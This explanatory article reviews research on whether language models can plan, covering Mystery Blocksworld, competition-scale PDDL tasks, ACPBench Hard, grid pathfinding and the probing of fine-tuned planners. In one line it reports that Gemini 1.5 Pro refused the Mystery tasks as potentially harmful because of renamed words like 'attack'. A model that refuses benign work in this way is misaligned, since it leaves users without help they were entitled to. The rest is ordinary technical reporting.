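Familiar words might make it easier for GPT-4 to keep track of the state, so its higher score with them doesn't prove that it was retrieving plans. "The hand is empty" is easy to connect with what the hand did last, while "Harmony" has to be looked up in the rules every time. A little evidence supports this explanation. When GPT-4 was given a worked example that spelled out the state before and after each action, and was asked to do the same, its plain score hardly changed (from 34% to 36%), but its Mystery score roughly doubled, from 4% to 9%.

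The new words can also mislead, because "attack" and "pain" have meanings of their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery tasks on the grounds that a reply might be harmful. Random strings avoid this problem, but they are long and easy to confuse.

In a better test, Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what each Mystery term meant in terms of blocks and suggested that it translate the task, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 reached 10%, recovering less than a third of the lost performance. It should have recovered most of it if unfamiliar words were the only obstacle. This is stronger evidence for Kambhampati's view than the original drop, although GPT-4 had to get two translations right as well as the plan.

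Two further findings fit the retrieval account. In the early study, InstructGPT-3 gave far fewer correct answers when the researchers used a different worked example, which suggests it had been matching the example's pattern. Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 was not noticeably better at tasks with short solutions than at those with longer ones. A program that searches for a plan, or works through one step by step, would normally do better on the short ones.

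### Replies at the time

In the June 2024 LessWrong forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2024) took the renaming results as the strongest evidence that making models larger would not be enough to turn them into general reasoners. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scrambled tasks would be much harder for people too. eggsyntax agreed that the wording was needlessly cryptic and thought that models might or might not do much better with grammatical sentences.

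Greenblatt's point weakens the comparison with people. Their 78% success rate comes from plain Blocksworld, and the Arizona studies did not report giving anyone the Mystery version. People also had help that the models did not. After writing a plan in their own words, they chose the matching actions from a list. In another comment on the same post, Greenblatt objected that all fifty people seemed to have received the same task, though the study's description could also mean that each person received a different one.

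A model that fails Mystery Blocksworld might still be able to reason, just as people who fail a logic puzzle can. A commenter on a later post gave the example of the Wason task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule and usually choose wrongly. But this is only a partial defence, because GPT-4 improved only a little when given the key to the scrambled names, and most people would presumably improve more.

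A commenter called Violet Hour thought that several of Kambhampati's examples were unfairly worded. One was the standard three-block task with a ban on moving C, which makes it impossible because A is underneath C. Violet Hour found that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, gave the right answer when the question was laid out more clearly. eggsyntax then found that it also did so with the original wording, but with the wrong explanation that C would have to move so that B could go underneath it. In fact, B needs to go on top of C, and the obstacle is that A is trapped. So the example does not clearly support either side.

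The o1-preview results changed eggsyntax's mind. In a follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax treats the jump on Mystery Blocksworld as the most important new evidence, since earlier models had almost completely failed there. Eggsyntax acknowledges that o1-preview used far more computation per task, but considers this irrelevant to whether a language model can reason at all. In a footnote, eggsyntax also accuses the Arizona group of moving the goalposts in its new paper, without giving details.

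The complaint is partly fair. Valmeekam and colleagues kept the claim that language models can't plan in their title, and they put o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", so that its success did not count against that claim. But they also revised their view, calling o1 an "approximate reasoner" after describing earlier models as "approximate retrievers", and the larger tasks exposed a real weakness. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), by the same group, describes reasoning models as much better at generating plans but still fallible, and recommends pairing them with an external verifier.

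The retrieval argument still has decent support as an account of GPT-4 answering directly, mainly from the experiment with the key, but it failed as a claim about what language models can ever do. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that o1-preview might have seen the Mystery vocabulary in training, since it had been public for two years, so they replaced it with new random strings. The model still solved 224 of the 600 tasks, and no stored plan could have contained those names. It may have recognised the tasks as Blocksworld in disguise, but it would still have had to work out what each string meant. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive with leading classical planners even when random strings replaced every name.

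The names still affected o1-preview's performance. It averaged 40 seconds on a plain task, 83 on a Mystery task and 111 on one with random strings, and it made more mistakes as the names became stranger. Fast Downward took 0.265 seconds on each.

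## The 2026 retest on planning competition tasks

In the PlanBench studies of 2024, o1-preview solved about a quarter of Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues tested later models on tasks with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, producing valid plans for 245 of 360 tasks across eight domains, compared with 234 for the best classical planner.

### How the test worked

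The eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each domain, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. They drew the task sizes from the same ranges as in the competition.

Each model received the PDDL files for a task, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a short checklist (use only the listed actions, make sure each one is applicable). It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan.

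Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, ran on the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The language models then repeated the test on obfuscated versions of the tasks, which used random strings as names. The planners' totals apply to both versions.

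| Program | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest improvement is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose tested versions date from April and August 2025. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and Corrêa and colleagues think its training on reasoning problems probably explains the difference.

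Models from just before that jump did worse on easier tasks. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine of them on 93 tasks from older competitions. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, solved 63%, while Fast Downward solved all but two tasks. The tasks were public, so the models may have seen some of the solutions.

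### Where the lead came from

| Domain | Largest task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With random names | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 284 children | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern on a floor) | 899 tiles | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic (a lift collecting passengers) | 470 passengers | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
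| Rovers (planetary vehicles gathering samples and images) | 29 rovers | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked cells) | 78 boxes | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate) | 474 spanners | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 |
| Transport (vehicles delivering packages) | 49 vehicles | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains combined, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, for example, the agent can pick up every spanner on its way to the gate and then tighten the nuts, however many there are.

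Gemini's written reasoning often follows a similar recipe for Blocksworld: put every block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This wastes moves when part of a tower is already correct, but it always works and needs no search. Large problems are harder for a classical planner, because with 477 blocks the action "stack X on Y" alone has about 227,000 versions.

Small gaps in these scores mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with normal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro had the same gain in Blocksworld. Random names should not make a task easier, so a difference of four in one domain may well be chance. The overall lead of 11 tasks could also disappear on a second run, so it is safer to conclude that the model and the planners now solve similar numbers of these tasks.

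Gemini 3.1 Pro still fails differently from the planners, because it lacks their guarantee that any plan returned is valid. It failed on 115 tasks, and a user without a verifier would not know which ones.

### The two domains on grids

Sokoban and Floortile both take place on a grid. In Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks, fewer than Scorpion Maidu's 22. In Floortile, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 26, more than Scorpion Maidu's 21. LAMA and DecStar solved only 10 Floortile tasks each.

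In Floortile, a robot cannot step on a painted tile, so the same procedure works across layouts: paint the far end first and retreat. LAMA probably does badly there partly because its estimate of the distance to the goal ignores the facts that actions make false, and so does not account for painted tiles blocking the way. Sokoban has no such procedure. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push may be permanent, and the safe order of pushes depends on the layout. The contrast suggests that the models struggle with layouts that need their own search more than with grids as such. Rovers fits this reading, since its vehicles move between waypoints rather than on a grid, and Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed there by even more than in Sokoban.

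Grids do stand out in the obfuscated results, however. Adding up the scores for the two grid domains and for the other six gives the following:

| Model | Grid domains, normal → random names | Share lost | Other domains, normal → random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 → 32 | 20% | 205 → 199 | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 → 24 | 40% | 193 → 179 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 25 → 10 | 60% | 180 → 142 | 21% |
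| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 → 8 | 47% | 146 → 134 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 → 0 | 100% | 142 → 93 | 35% |

Every model lost a much larger share on the grids. One likely reason is that cells in PDDL tasks usually have names containing their row and column, so "tile 3-4" is visibly next to "tile 3-5". Random strings remove those coordinates, so the model has to rebuild the map from a list of which cells are adjacent.

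If that explanation is right, part of the models' spatial skill depends on convenient labels. But the numbers are small, especially for the weaker models, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test coordinates separately. The PDDL file also stated every connection between cells, so no model had to read a picture or work out the layout from a description, as a robot might.

Goebel and Zips also included a grid domain, Tidybot, in which robots with limited reach tidy objects that can block one another. All nine models they tested struggled with it, while most did well in Blocksworld and a lift domain. Tidybot combines a grid with several other difficulties, so the low scores cannot be attributed to spatial planning alone.

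### Did the model recognise the tasks?

A model might do well on an obfuscated task by working out which familiar puzzle it is. Corrêa and colleagues could check this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google's interface lets users see the model's reasoning. The model regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. For example, it would recognize Sokoban from rules that described pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four domains, Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner.

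In the four domains it did not recognise, the model went from 141 tasks solved to 134, losing 4, 1, 1 and 1. If its success depended on recalling known puzzles, its score should have collapsed there. In the four domains it did recognise, it went from 104 to 97, also a net loss of seven, including a drop of seven in Floortile. Recognition therefore gave no obvious protection, although the losses might have been larger without it.

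This is strong evidence against the retrieval argument, which predicts a steep drop once the names change. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none, as the argument predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not drop steeply. The tasks were also new, and many needed plans far longer than any in PlanBench, so the training data is unlikely to contain a close match.

A weaker version of the argument could still be right, because Gemini may have learned general methods, such as clearing everything before building, from the many planning problems in its training data. But like o1-preview before it, Gemini still had to work out what the random strings meant, and that seems to count as planning. The check could also miss a model that draws on a familiar domain without naming it in its reasoning. All eight domains were public before the test, so new tasks in a newly invented domain would provide stronger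 evidence.

Obfuscating the names still made Gemini 3.1 Pro write substantially more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

### Cost and the shortest plan

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved. DeepSeek-R1, the only model whose size Corrêa and colleagues give, has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. They put the difference in energy and time between the planners and the language models at several orders of magnitude.

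At that price difference, a user with PDDL files could run all three planners. Using the best planner for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. The model makes more sense when nobody has written the PDDL, but this test did not cover that case.

The comparison also accepted any valid plan, regardless of length. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at it. Some planners can prove that no shorter plan exists. A language model that writes out a plan gives no such guarantee, and a recipe like "put everything on the table first" often produces a longer plan than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining the two, with models handling ordinary language and incomplete descriptions and planners providing the guarantees.

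### Why models fail at listing the allowed actions

Another benchmark seems to contradict these results. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ACPBench Hard* that even the best models they tested had "a very long way to go" before they could plan reliably. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

ACPBench Hard grew out of an easier test, *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which broke planning into separate skills and tested each with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o averaged 78% on the multiple-choice questions, and o1-preview averaged 87%. ACPBench Hard removes the options, so the model must produce the answer itself. It has 1,040 questions of eight types, covering 13 domains.

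One question describes a ferry at location 0 with car 2 on board, gives the positions of 19 other cars, and asks for every allowed action. The only two are unloading the car and sailing to location 1. An answer gets credit only if it lists both and nothing else.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer open models on the same questions. The table includes the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized Chinese model.

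| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every allowed action | 25 | 44 | 5 | 39 |
| List the facts that an action changes | 78 | 89 | 77 | 76 |
| Find the first faulty step in a plan | 62 | 26 | 53 | 93 |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | 55 | 80 | 36 | – |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 24 | 57 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 1 | 12 | 1 | 7 |

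The first three columns come from models released between 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test also put some of these models at a disadvantage, because Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, possibly in different versions. In Kokel and colleagues' test it found a useful next action only 36% of the time, but in the other study, where it could reason at length, it wrote complete valid plans for 157 of the 360 competition tasks. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B, which had a limit of 4,000 tokens, scored 78% on choosing the next action but 0% on listing the allowed ones. An action has to be allowed before it can bring the goal closer, so the zero is probably due to the format or length of the answer.

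The scores also depend on the lack of partial credit, which would have raised o1-preview's result for listing actions from 44% to 57%. A model can write a valid plan without a complete list of actions, because it only needs one suitable action at each step. But a search program may overlook the only solution if the list is missing actions, and may return a plan that cannot be executed if the list contains invented ones. ACPBench Hard is therefore a better test of whether a model could serve as part of a planner than of whether it can plan by itself.

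But short answers do not explain everything. Qwen3.5-27B could write up to 32,768 tokens and found the first faulty step 93% of the time, yet it still listed the allowed actions correctly in only 39% of cases. Huang and colleagues argue that the questions draw on two abilities. One is following what a given action does. The other is surveying everything that could or could not happen from a given state. They model the chance of a correct answer as

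p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on each, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 0.9 chance on the first part and 0.1 on the second answers correctly only 9% of the time. This version predicted the answers better than one in which the abilities could offset each other.

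The first ability rose steeply with model size and step-by-step reasoning, while the second stayed roughly flat. The researchers tested the second directly by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, and its score on naming an impossible fact rose from 55% to 70%. A partial list misled the model, and its score fell to 37%. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

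This may help explain the Sokoban results, since a player has to recognize when a box can no longer reach any goal. Huang and colleagues did not test that connection. Their largest models had 27 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the second ability also stays flat in the strongest commercial models.

### Hard problems and unfamiliar names

A model may fail because a task is complicated or because its wording is strange. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separate these causes in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which stays the same when actions and facts are renamed. They then replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in 40 small Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones.

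With normal names, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of the 40 tasks (67.5%). With a quarter of the names replaced it solved 62.5%, with half 47.5%, with three quarters 37.5% and with all of them 40%. With replaced names, the model wrote more actions that were malformed or not allowed, but it never declined to answer. The tasks were otherwise identical, so the drop must be due to the names, chance or both. Chance is a real concern with only 40 tasks, and the 95% intervals for the first and last scores overlap slightly.

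On separately generated tasks in the same study, the same model solved 30% in plain Blocksworld and 35% in a renamed version. Debnath and colleagues leave the higher score on the renamed version as an open question.

They also found that a task's structural difficulty is easy to estimate without solving it. An old planning heuristic counts how many rounds of actions each unmet part of the goal would need if actions never made any fact false, then adds up the counts. Its ranking of tasks correlated at 0.93 with the ranking by shortest plan length, where 1 is a perfect match. A neural network the researchers built for the purpose reached 0.40. The heuristic cannot predict how a model will handle strange names, so a system that sends easy tasks to a model and hard ones to a planner also needs records of that model's past performance.

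The study by Debnath and colleagues does not conflict with the competition results, because they make no claim about frontier models. Qwen 2.5-72B is a 2024 model that does not write long reasoning by default, and the test limited its output to 2,048 tokens. With full renaming, it lost about 41% of its successes. On the competition tasks, DeepSeek-R1 lost the same share, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%.

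Newer models do not always score higher on planning tests. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% of PlanBench's 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%. The older o1-preview had solved more than half of the Mystery tasks in 2024, so the most likely explanation for GPT-5.2's score is that it ran with little or no reasoning.

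### Results from later models

The closest results for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro come from *PetriBench* (2026), a different kind of test that measures how well models reason about systems whose state keeps changing. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.5% on easy questions, 82.5% on medium ones and 69% on hard ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 94%, 74% and 54.5%. Many weaker models scored close to 50% at every level, which looks like guessing between two answers. If so, Claude Opus 5 was not far above chance on the hard questions.

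More reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on hard questions rose from 42.5% at the medium reasoning setting to 65% at high and 69% at the highest. But Claude Opus 5 did better at high (60%) than at the highest setting.

In April 2026, the *Spatial Competence Benchmark* found the same weakness on spatial tasks across three families of models. Programs or physics simulators check the answers to its 22 tasks. The best models scored 57.6% overall, and all three families did worst on the planning tasks. Their most common error was an answer that looked right in each part but broke a constraint as a whole.

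## Finding a path when the grid grows

In the grid tasks of the planning competition, the PDDL file listed which cells were next to each other. PPNL (Path Planning from Natural Language), a benchmark that Aghzal and colleagues published in 2023, gives only the size of the grid and the positions of the obstacles, so the model has to work out which cells connect. Aghzal and colleagues used it to compare small models trained on thousands of solved tasks with GPT-4, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. The best trained model solved nearly every new grid of the size it was trained on, but adding one row and one column almost halved its success rate.

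### One task and six measures

In one PPNL task, the model has to find a path from (4,2) to (0,5) on a 6×6 grid with obstacles at (0,3), (2,5) and (5,2). The first number in each pair is the row, counted from the top, and the second is the column.

```
col      0  1  2  3  4  5
row 0    .  .  .  #  .  G
row 1    .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  .  .  .  #
row 3    .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4    .  .  S  .  .  .
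row 5    .  .  #  .  .  .
```

"Up, up, up, right, right, up, right" is a valid answer. Going all the way up first runs into the obstacle at (0,3), and going all the way right first runs into the one at (2,5). The shortest possible route takes seven moves, and 20 routes of that length avoid the obstacles.

The training tasks came from 668 grids of this size with one to five obstacles, and another 168 such grids served as a test. Three further test sets changed one thing at a time: 125 grids were 5×5, 125 were 7×7, and 150 were 6×6 with 6 to 11 obstacles. A*, a standard search algorithm, supplied a shortest route for each task. Aghzal and colleagues used six measures. Besides the success rate, the feasible rate (executable paths) and the distance left to the goal, they recorded:

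- **Optimal rate:** the share solved in the fewest possible moves.
- **Exact match:** the share where the model gave the same route as A*. In the example above, 19 of the 20 shortest routes would not count.
- **Unreachable accuracy:** the share of impossible tasks that the model identifies as impossible. The other measures leave these tasks out.

### Models trained on 6×6 grids

The trained models were BART and T5, small language models from Facebook and Google, in two sizes each. They learned to write the moves directly, without reasoning. The table gives success rates in percent and includes GPT-4 with two kinds of prompt. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the second also included warnings about obstacles just ahead.

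| Model | New 6×6 grids | 5×5 | 7×7 | 6×6, 6–11 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 80.8 | 90.5 | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| BART-large | 94.1 | 96.4 | 58.6 | 36.9 |
| T5-base | 97.9 | 96.9 | 54.8 | 85.7 |
| T5-large | 97.7 | 96.5 | 54.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 78.7 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4, with feedback | 96.1 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 83.0 |

On 7×7 grids, T5-base mostly failed by ending in the wrong place. Its paths were executable 88% of the time, but about a third of all its paths broke no rules and still missed the goal, by 1.6 moves on average.

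Longer routes can't explain much of this. Opposite corners of an empty 6×6 grid are ten moves apart, and fewer than 1% of start–goal pairs on a 7×7 grid are further apart than that. Unfamiliar coordinates fit the results better. Rows and columns in a 6×6 grid run from 0 to 5, so no training task contained the coordinate 6. On a 7×7 grid, the probability that a random start and goal both fall outside the new row and column is 36/49 × 35/48, or 54%. T5-base solved 54.8% of the tasks and T5-large solved 54.3%.

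The match also holds for tasks with two to six goals. The chance that the start and every goal avoid the new row and column averages 22%, and T5-base solved about 21%. This is an inference from the totals, and the BART models fit it less well. If the inference is right, T5 failed mainly because it could not handle a new number, rather than because the grid was too big to plan on.

Extra obstacles caused a different failure. T5-base still solved 85.7% of the crowded grids, and almost all its failures there were collisions.

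T5-base also gave exactly the same route as A* on 97.0% of the new 6×6 tasks. Many tasks have several shortest routes, so the model had evidently learned which one A* tends to pick. Aghzal and colleagues reason that if a model were just imitating patterns, its exact-match rate would be about as high as its success rate. They conclude that their models were not just imitating, because exact match was much lower than success for GPT-4, and for T5-base when there were several goals (65.9% against 94.8%). With one goal, T5-base's two rates were almost equal, so by the same test it looks like an imitator. Imitating A* on an unfamiliar grid is still an achievement, since the model has to take account of where the obstacles are.

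### Prompting GPT-4

Because GPT-4 was expensive to run, Aghzal and colleagues tested it on samples of 250 to 336 tasks. Given only worked examples, it solved 51.8% of the ordinary 6×6 tasks with five examples, 49.7% with ten and 54.2% with fifteen. Success rose to 75.7% when it was told to write down its new position after every move, and all the remaining failures were collisions. With step-by-step prompting, it described where the goal and obstacles were before choosing a route, and solved 78.7%.

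The version with feedback reached 96.1%. It worked as a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes a complete route.
2. A program follows the route and stops just before the first obstacle.
3. The program reports the current position and the obstacle ahead.
4. GPT-4 writes a new route from there, with three attempts in all.

The walker never enters a blocked cell, so every path is executable by design. The 100% feasible rate therefore comes from the program and does not show that GPT-4 had learned to avoid obstacles. A collision uses up one of GPT-4's attempts but ends the task for T5.

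GPT-4 could still fail by using up its attempts. On the crowded grids its success rate fell to 83.0%, and the failed runs ended an average of 7.3 moves from the goal, compared with 5.3 on ordinary grids. More obstacles mean more interruptions, and GPT-4 cannot tell from a warning about the next cell whether the way around it leads to the goal. Aghzal and colleagues expected more attempts to help.

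GPT-4 did slightly better on 7×7 grids than on 6×6 grids with either prompt, perhaps because the same number of obstacles leaves more open space on a bigger grid.

### Several goals

With several goals to visit, GPT-4 reached all of them in 89.3% of tasks, but it took the shortest route in only 38.9%. (That is a share of all tasks. Among the routes that reached every goal, about 44% were as short as possible.)

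Much of the waste came from the order in which GPT-4 visited the goals. It first chose an order, then found a path for each leg with feedback. Choosing the order is a small version of the travelling salesman problem, and six goals can be visited in 720 orders. GPT-4 picked an optimal order 47% of the time, or 51% when the prompt asked for the shortest route. Collisions added detours. Even with a single goal, GPT-4 with feedback succeeded on 96.1% of tasks but took the shortest possible route on only 87.1%.

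The feedback could not correct a poor order of goals, because a route that avoids obstacles triggers no warning, however long it is. T5-base, which was trained on routes from an exact solver, produced a shortest route in 84.5% of multi-goal tasks on familiar grids.

### Goals that cannot be reached

Randomly placed obstacles sometimes block every path to the goal, and the correct answer is then "Goal not reachable". The main sample used to test GPT-4 contained only two such tasks, and GPT-4 missed both with every prompt. The full 6×6 test set contained about 17, of which T5-base identified seven. Aghzal and colleagues reasonably drew no firm conclusion from so few cases.

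The crowded grids are better evidence, because about 690 of their 4,500 single-goal tasks were impossible. T5-base identified 9% of these. GPT-4 with feedback identified 20% of a sample of about forty.

T5-base had seen only about 65 impossible tasks in its single-goal training. After training on the multi-goal set, which had several hundred, it identified 88% of impossible tasks on new 6×6 grids but only 22% on crowded ones. It had probably learned to recognise simple cases, such as a corner with both neighbours blocked, but not to check whether a larger area was closed off. That check requires finding everywhere the walker could reach, and models also did poorly at this in ACPBench Hard.

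### Size, distance and the number of turns

In *Look Further Ahead*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2024) pointed out that PPNL was too easy because a model can find a clear path by luck on a small grid with scattered obstacles. They moved to 25×25 grids with walls and large blocks, where GPT-4's success fell as the paths became longer.

Larger grids usually have more distant goals, so an experiment has to be designed to separate the effects of grid size and distance. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 and tested it on maps up to 10×10. Some versions learned to write only the moves, while others also learned to write intermediate steps, in several formats. In the table, a distant goal is at least six rows or six columns away, further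 than any in training. The last column comes from a separate experiment that placed the training maps inside 10×10 frames, so that the model had already seen every coordinate. Figures are percentages of maps solved.

| What the model learned to write | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant goals | 10×10 frame, distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 87 | 60 | 7 | 0 |
| Reasons for each move | 91 | 59 | 9 | 0 |
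| Reasons and updated coordinates | 95 | 92 | 83 | 55 |
| The same, trained on every shortest route | 93 | 95 | 91 | 85 |
| A record of an A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 | 62 |

The last column shows that unfamiliar coordinates are not the only obstacle: a model that writes only moves fails on distant goals even when it knows all the numbers. Writing out the updated position after each move made the biggest difference, much as it had for GPT-4 in 2023. (Newer maze tests, such as *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), also find that the format of the map matters.)

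Training on every shortest route for each map also helped, possibly because a model that sees only one solution per map learns that solution instead of the rule behind it. *CARL* (2026) gives the same explanation for why reinforcement learning, which rewards any plan that works, outperformed imitation in its tests.

Winding routes remained hard. The version trained on A* records solved 11% of larger maps whose shortest route needed five turns, and 1% of those needing eight. This was partly because it had seen too few such routes in training. After training on 1,000 extra maps whose routes used all four directions, it solved 55% of larger maps of that kind, up from 17%.

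Models could fail on longer routes simply because there are more places to go wrong. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested this with small models trained from scratch. The models first learned the layout of several maps from random walks, then learned shortest paths on one of them. They solved over 90% of tasks on the other maps, as long as the paths were no longer than those in training. On paths of 31 to 40 moves, well beyond the training range, they solved 53% of tasks on the map where they had learned shortest paths.

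Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two halves that were short enough to be familiar, and tested the halves separately. Let L mean that the model solves the whole path and H that it solves both halves. Then

P(L) = P(L | H) × P(H) + P(L and not H)

For the 31-to-40-move paths, this gives 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.53. The model could solve both halves of a path 80% of the time, but it still failed on 41% of those paths as a whole. For paths of 21 to 30 moves, it failed on 19% of the paths whose halves it could solve. So the main problem was combining the parts into a longer route, not solving the parts themselves. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best result from imitation.

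Unlike PPNL's models, these models had to store the maps in their weights, which put them at a disadvantage. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why imitation leaves such maps incomplete. A model may fail to learn even some connections that appear in its training paths.

Large models without special training also lose accuracy as routes get longer. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) gave such models the full layout of a grid as text and asked for a complete plan. The paper's revised version covers models from 2026. Turning counts as an action, so the route lengths here are not directly comparable with PPNL's. The table shows the percentage of plans that worked on the first attempt.

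| Actions needed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 99.7 | 88.2 | 61.4 |
| 11–15 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 19.6 |
| 16–20 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 17.7 |
| 21–30 | 48.1 | 59.6 | 8.2 |
| Over 30 | 22.2 | 36.4 | 6.1 |

With 120 obstacles on the grid, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48% of tasks on the second-largest size and 80% on the largest, where the obstacles were more spread out, so size alone was not the problem here either. Its written working suggests why. It proposed an L-shaped route with a single turn, checked the list of objects for obstacles along it, and shifted the route by a row or column if it found one. This works well unless every such route is blocked, which is more likely over longer distances and on crowded grids.

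The models were much better at following a given plan than at writing one. On sequences of 26 or more actions, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly predicted the final position and direction 77% of the time, and Kimi K2.5 did so 93% of the time. Malek and colleagues left the reasoning settings at their defaults, so the same models might plan further ahead with more reasoning.

### What fine-tuning teaches a model

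A trained model that solves nearly every familiar task may have learned how actions change the world, or only which moves tend to follow others. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked inside a model to find out which it had learned. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on plans for Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics domain. In both domains, unlike in Sokoban, the model can undo its moves.

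The researchers compared three kinds of training plan: plans from the classical planner Fast Downward, random walks of two to five allowed actions with the final state as the goal, and random walks that never returned to an earlier state. All three produced models that solved nearly every new task of the size used in training, with an average success rate of 99.2%.

Emami and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to extract a fact from the numbers inside a model. At a random point in a plan, the probes could identify the allowed next actions almost perfectly. They were less reliable at identifying the state itself. In Blocksworld, they could detect whether the arm was empty but often not which block was on which. Part of that difference may come from the probes' training data, since "the arm is empty" is true about half the time, while a statement that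 one particular block is on another is rarely true.

In the second test, the researchers listed every possible next action and checked whether the model gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one. The table gives the Blocksworld results in percent and the results on larger tasks. Training tasks had three to five blocks.

| Training plans | Allowed actions ranked above forbidden ones | Six blocks: executable | Six blocks: goal reached | Ten blocks: executable | Ten blocks: goal reached |
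|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 72 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Random walks without repeats | 36 | 53 | 53 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast Downward's plans | 9 | 64 | 59 | 10 | 6 |

The model trained on Fast Downward's plans did worst on the ranking test, although the probes found the necessary information in it. This is probably because a planner's examples contain only useful actions, so they did not teach the model to rate an allowed but pointless action above a forbidden one. Random walks contain all sorts of allowed actions, and the model trained on them learned to favour any action the rules permit.

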